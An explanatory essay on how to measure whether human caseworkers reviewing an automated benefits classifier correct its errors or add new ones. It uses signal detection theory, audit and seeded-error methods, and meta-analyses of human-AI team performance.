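Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 applications one of two labels, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 60 labels, and 50 of those were wrong. Reviewer B overrides 60 labels chosen at random, and 6 of those were wrong. Because there are only two labels, overriding a wrong label corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error. Reviewer A therefore reduces the number of errors from 100 to 100 − 50 + 10 = 60, while Reviewer B increases it to 100 − 6 + 54 = 148.

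Both reviewers have an override rate of 6%, so the town needs two other figures to tell them apart. The hit rate is the share of wrong labels that a reviewer overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of correct labels that she overrides.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50 of 100 = 50% | 6 of 100 = 6% |
| False-override rate | 10 of 900 = 1.1% | 54 of 900 = 6% |
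| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.29 | 0 |
| Bias (*c*) | 1.14 | 1.55 |
| Errors after review | 60 | 148 |

Sensitivity and response bias are measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to reviewers. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can detect errors, and response bias is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives.

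In the standard model, every file gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the label is wrong. Wrong labels produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, so she has to set a criterion and override only when the evidence exceeds it. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, define sensitivity as the distance between the averages of the two groups. If both groups follow normal curves of equal width, the measures are:

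*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-override rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-override rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(1.1%) = −2.29. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer can't tell wrong labels from right ones. A positive *c* means she leans towards accepting, as both A and B do.

Low sensitivity and an overly strict criterion need different remedies. Ines has almost no sensitivity because her screen shows only a name, a label and a score, and encouraging her to override more would make her like reviewer B. Marek reads the files and recognises wrong labels, but his criterion is too strict because his manager marks him down for overrides. Changing how he is managed would help more than training him.

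### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let *W* be the number of wrong labels, *R* the number of right ones, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-override rate. Review corrects *hW* errors and adds *fR* new ones. If all errors cost the same, it helps only if *hW* > *fR*, which means

*h* / *f* > *R* / *W*

Review reduces errors only if the hit rate divided by the false-override rate exceeds the number of right labels for every wrong one. That number is 9 when 10% of labels are wrong and 99 when 1% are wrong. Reviewer A's ratio of 45 is high enough in the first case but not the second, and reviewer B's ratio of 1 is too low in both.

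| Wrong labels per 1,000 | Ratio needed | Errors after A's review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 60 |
| 50 | 19 | 36 |
| 20 | 49 | 21 |
| 10 | 99 | 16 |

If A keeps working in the same way, her review starts to do harm once the classifier's error rate falls below about 2.2%. She still overrides about one correct label in 90, but there are then far more correct labels for each wrong one.

She could respond by overriding only when she is surer. Under the normal-curve model, the best criterion for a 1% error rate would have her override about three labels in 1,000. She would correct about two of the ten wrong labels and change one right label to a wrong one, leaving nine errors instead of ten. An auditor who went by the override rate would suspect her of merely ratifying the classifier's labels, although she would be reviewing as well as her sensitivity allows.

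People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes earlier research by Papesh and Goldinger in which people judged whether two photos showed the same person. They missed 25% of the mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only 10% were. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and the effect has proved hard to reduce. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect as a shift in the criterion. To the extent that it is such a shift, part of it is the sensible caution that the formula recommends, because a reviewer with a stricter criterion also changes fewer correct labels to wrong ones. However, a reviewer who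 stops looking also loses sensitivity.

Unequal costs change the condition to

*h* / *f* > (*R* / *W*) × (cost of a false override / cost of leaving a wrong label)

Suppose caseworkers review only "joint household" labels, of which 1% are wrong. A wrong label that stands may leave an applicant unable to pay her rent, while a false override overpays a couple. If the town considers the first mistake ten times as bad, the ratio needed drops from 99 to 9.9, and A's review is worth having. For "single household" labels with the same error rate, the false override is the worse mistake, and the ratio needed rises to 990. The town might therefore let A raise payments on her own authority but not cut them. VioGén's rule that Spanish officers could raise a risk level but not lower it follows the same logic.

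### Testing reviewers at work

With two labels and equally serious errors, review improves decisions when more than half of the overrides are right. The town can check this without knowing how many errors the classifier makes. A careful check of each reviewer's 60 overrides would show that A was right 50 times and B six times. With more than two labels, an override can also replace one wrong label with another, so only overrides that give the correct label should count as right.

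To learn what reviewers miss, the town must also audit labels they accepted. Reviewers A and B each accepted 940 labels, of which 50 of A's and 94 of B's were wrong. In a random sample of 200 accepted labels from each reviewer, an auditor should find about 11 errors for A and 20 for B. The auditor should label the files without seeing the earlier labels. Even then, she can't find an error if the file omits the fact that would reveal it.

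The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. A random 10% sample of A's 1,000 decisions would contain about six overrides. The town would learn more from 100 files if it checked all 60 overrides and 40 of the acceptances, then weighted the results by each group's share of all decisions.

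A second method is to have another person label a sample blind. The checklist recommends regular tests of how staff decide without the system, and independent review by more than one person when a decision has legal effects or a high impact. Blind labels show how well people would do alone, which overrides can't show. But the second person also makes mistakes. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, she is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 59 of 1,000 applications, and the classifier will be wrong in fewer than ten of those. Somebody has to settle each disagreement from the facts, because treating the blind label as correct would make a good classifier look much worse than it is.

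Seeded errors, which are wrong labels that the organisation plants on purpose, avoid this problem because the organisation already knows the right answer. Airports have long used them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this software, and airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too much. Some of the projected images look unrealistic, and if a screener learns to recognise fakes by their flaws, her score will overstate how well she finds real weapons.

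In benefits work, seeded files have to contain errors like those the classifier makes, and the planners may not know all of those. If half the files in a test are wrong, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they do in an ordinary week. Including four seeded files in each day's 400 would disturb the work less and would yield 40 in ten days. But if a caseworker caught 20 of the 40, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 66%.

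False overrides are even harder to measure. Suppose she also overrode 3 of 300 labels that the town had confirmed as right. That is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Even if her hit rate were exactly 50%, the ratio of her hit rate to her false override rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 240, so the town would not know whether she passes the threshold of 99. It takes more checked files to show that a reviewer improves on a classifier when the classifier is more accurate.

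Seeded errors should go in both directions. In Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos's *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), 1,339 Greek teachers each saw one student's exercise with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some exercises, which had four of the five answers correct, and 2 for the others, which had only one correct. The sheet showed which answers were correct. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

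When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought an AI had given it ended up about 1.6 points away. The second error is 14% larger. Goulas and colleagues report 22%, from a regression that apparently adjusts for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference, so a test that used only generous marks would have found no sign of special deference to AI. The experiment also shows a limit of counting overrides, since a teacher who changed a 5 to a 6 when the fair mark was 8 overrode the mark but left most of the error.

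Another test changes the label that caseworkers see. The town copies old files and labels each one "joint household" for some caseworkers and "single household" for others. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) gives terms for the possible responses, using the example of an employer who receives a recommendation to hire or not to hire. The employer ignores the recommendation by making the same decision whatever it is, complies by always following it, or defies it by always doing the opposite. A further group makes one decision without a recommendation and the opposite decision when given either one.

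Each caseworker can see a file for the first time only once, so the test compares groups shown different suggestions. Suppose 90% of caseworkers choose "joint household" when that is the suggestion on screen, and 30% choose it when the suggestion is "single household". The difference of 60 percentage points is the share who would follow either suggestion minus the share who would do the opposite of either. If nobody would do the opposite, the displayed label alone decided the result for 60% of caseworkers. For a file with a valid lodger's contract, that would be strong evidence of ratification.

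Swapping labels doesn't show whether following the label was a mistake, though. If the classifier is nearly perfect and the file is unclear, following the label may be the best policy. Caseworkers may also become suspicious if absurd labels keep turning up. The town would also have to use practice copies so that a swapped label never affected a real applicant.

The EDPS checklist includes several of these methods, such as planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. Its example performance indicators are the error detection rate and the override frequency. These two are not enough on their own, because a reviewer who overrode every label would detect every error. The checklist also calls for measuring how oversight affects the quality of decisions, which would reveal this problem. The EDPS presents the checklist as an aid to reflection, not a formal test of compliance.

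Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, doubt that a checklist can establish that oversight works. Experiments can establish this, but they require people trained in research methods, their results may not apply to another workplace, and they may have to be repeated when the system or the staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using a checklist first and an experiment where the checklist's results are unclear. That would keep costs down, but the answer to an item such as "staff have received training on automation bias" can be clear without showing whether staff catch errors.

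### Tasks without a single right answer

Calculating hit and false-override rates requires knowing which labels are wrong, and in an interpretive task, people may not agree on which ones are.

One solution is to choose a standard and state it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that anyone who measures how well people detect unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. The same applies to households. Ruth, who counts lodgers as partners, has a poor hit rate under the town's regulations but makes no mistakes under her own definition. The town can use her score against the regulations to judge how well she applies them, but not whether they define a household sensibly.

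Another option is to allow degrees of error. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, extend the theory to events that are only partly a signal, so that one response can be partly a hit and partly a false alarm. Suppose ten experts label a file blind and seven choose "joint household". The classifier's label "single household" could then count as wrong to a degree of 0.7, and overriding it would be 0.7 of a hit and 0.3 of a false override. This keeps borderline files in the calculation without treating them as clear. But it also treats disagreement between experts as a property of the file, and 0.7 would be a poor summary if the three dissenting experts were the only ones with relevant experience, such as having lived with a lodger.

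Swapping the classifier's label while keeping the evidence the same tests reviewers without requiring anyone to know the correct decision. So does keeping the label and changing the evidence. For example, caseworkers might see a file with or without a letter explaining that the second adult is a temporary carer. If the letter matters under every definition of a household, it should change some of the decisions. If swapping the label changes many decisions and adding the letter changes none, the caseworkers are responding to the classifier rather than the case.

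The town can also deliberately insert clear mistakes, such as a label based on another applicant's bank statement, to test whether reviewers read the file. This works even when the file's interpretation is open to disagreement. If reviewers give reasons for a random sample of labels, a second person can check whether the facts they cite are in the file, though a fluent writer can justify a label she accepted without thinking.

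### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A positive value means the combination did better.

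| Combination compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

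People usually performed better with an AI's help, but when the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person usually made the results worse. Classification belongs in the third row of the table because a reviewer picks from a fixed list of categories. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern well, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both. People's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 55% alone and 69% with the AI. Their accuracy at identifying birds was 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Human review therefore made the labels less accurate than the AI's own for the hotel reviews and more accurate for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

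The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly biased against the combination. When people and AI perform about equally well, the one that scores higher in an experiment may do so by chance, so the combination is compared with an inflated score. This bias can't explain the large loss where AI was clearly better. The results also come from short experiments, often on tasks where people had no information of their own. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted.

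Later research has not confirmed that improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyze 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, few of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results contribute to the second figure, because most studies never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those studies may differ in other ways.

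This analysis is itself an example of human review, because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers then checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check. A second AI checked its own sample of 30 papers screened by title and abstract, and agreed with 90% of the decisions. With so few papers, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

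Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful reading of the 2024 results. Participants in a typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. Where people received explanations but no feedback, human–AI combinations clearly did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). Where they received both, *g* was 0.30, but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. No study assigned feedback at random, so something else about these experiments may explain the difference. Feedback also didn't correct the physicians who kept believing in a meaningless classification of patients. Still, a caseworker who never sees the outcomes of her overrides has little chance of learning when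 to trust her own judgment.

Medical reviews often don't compare AI-assisted doctors with AI alone, which would show whether a doctor's involvement adds anything. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports that clinicians detected 66% of cancers alone and 79% with AI, and correctly cleared 82% of healthy cases alone and 87% with AI, though the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Feuerriegel (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, reports a modest gain for physicians who used language models (*g* = 0.20). Both compare assisted doctors with unassisted ones, so their results support giving doctors AI but don't show whether doctors improve on the AI's own decisions.

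People sometimes make better decisions than an AI would. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses a randomised trial in which judges received a risk score for some cash bail decisions and not for others. The scores did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and replacing the judges with the score or with a language model would have made the decisions worse.

### If reviewers make a better classifier worse

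The EDPS checklist warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production. Correcting individual labels helps most when a classifier is often wrong, so an organisation that follows the checklist will tend to have classifiers so accurate that most reviewers can't improve the labels by checking every one.

However, the break-even ratio depends on the error rate among the files a reviewer sees, and the town can choose those files. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong and 100 applicants contest theirs, including 8 of the 10 with wrong labels. The contested files then have 11.5 right labels for each wrong one, well below A's ratio of 45. If she reviews only these files and catches half the errors, she corrects four labels and spoils one. That leaves 7 errors, compared with 16 if she reviews all 1,000 files. She would probably do better, because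 applicants who object can also send in a contract or letter that the classifier never had. But reviewing only contested files doesn't help the two people with wrong labels who didn't object.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The AI alone did better than 78% of them on one common measure, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed that AI should read the cases on which it is confident and clinicians should read the rest, with AI advice only when they are unsure. Clinicians would still need to check a random sample of the AI's cases to catch mistakes it made confidently.

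A reviewer could also check the whole queue but need a second caseworker's agreement to override a label. At a 1% error rate, A objects to 16 labels in 1,000, of which 5 are wrong and 11 are right. If a second caseworker labeled those 16 files blind and was right 90% of the time, she would correct 4.5 of the 5 wrong labels and spoil 1.1 of the 11 right ones. That would leave 6.6 errors in the 1,000 labels, compared with 10 without review and 16 if A could override alone. The real gain would be smaller if the second caseworker tended to make the same mistakes as A on the same files.

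People can do other work that doesn't require them to label individual cases more accurately than the classifier. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for oversight. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they find faulty outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires people and the system to do better together than either does alone. A town whose caseworkers can't achieve synergy with the classifier may still need them for a handover.

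Somebody has to notice when a handover is needed. If the classifier's error rate rose from 1% to 5%, a random sample of 200 carefully checked files would contain about ten wrong labels instead of two. The checkers would not have to be faster or better at labelling than the classifier, because they could spend an hour on a file and telephone the applicant. They would also find the temporary carers for whom the scheme has no category. The EDPS checklist would give staff "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The town could use that authority only if enough caseworkers could still label applications without the classifier.
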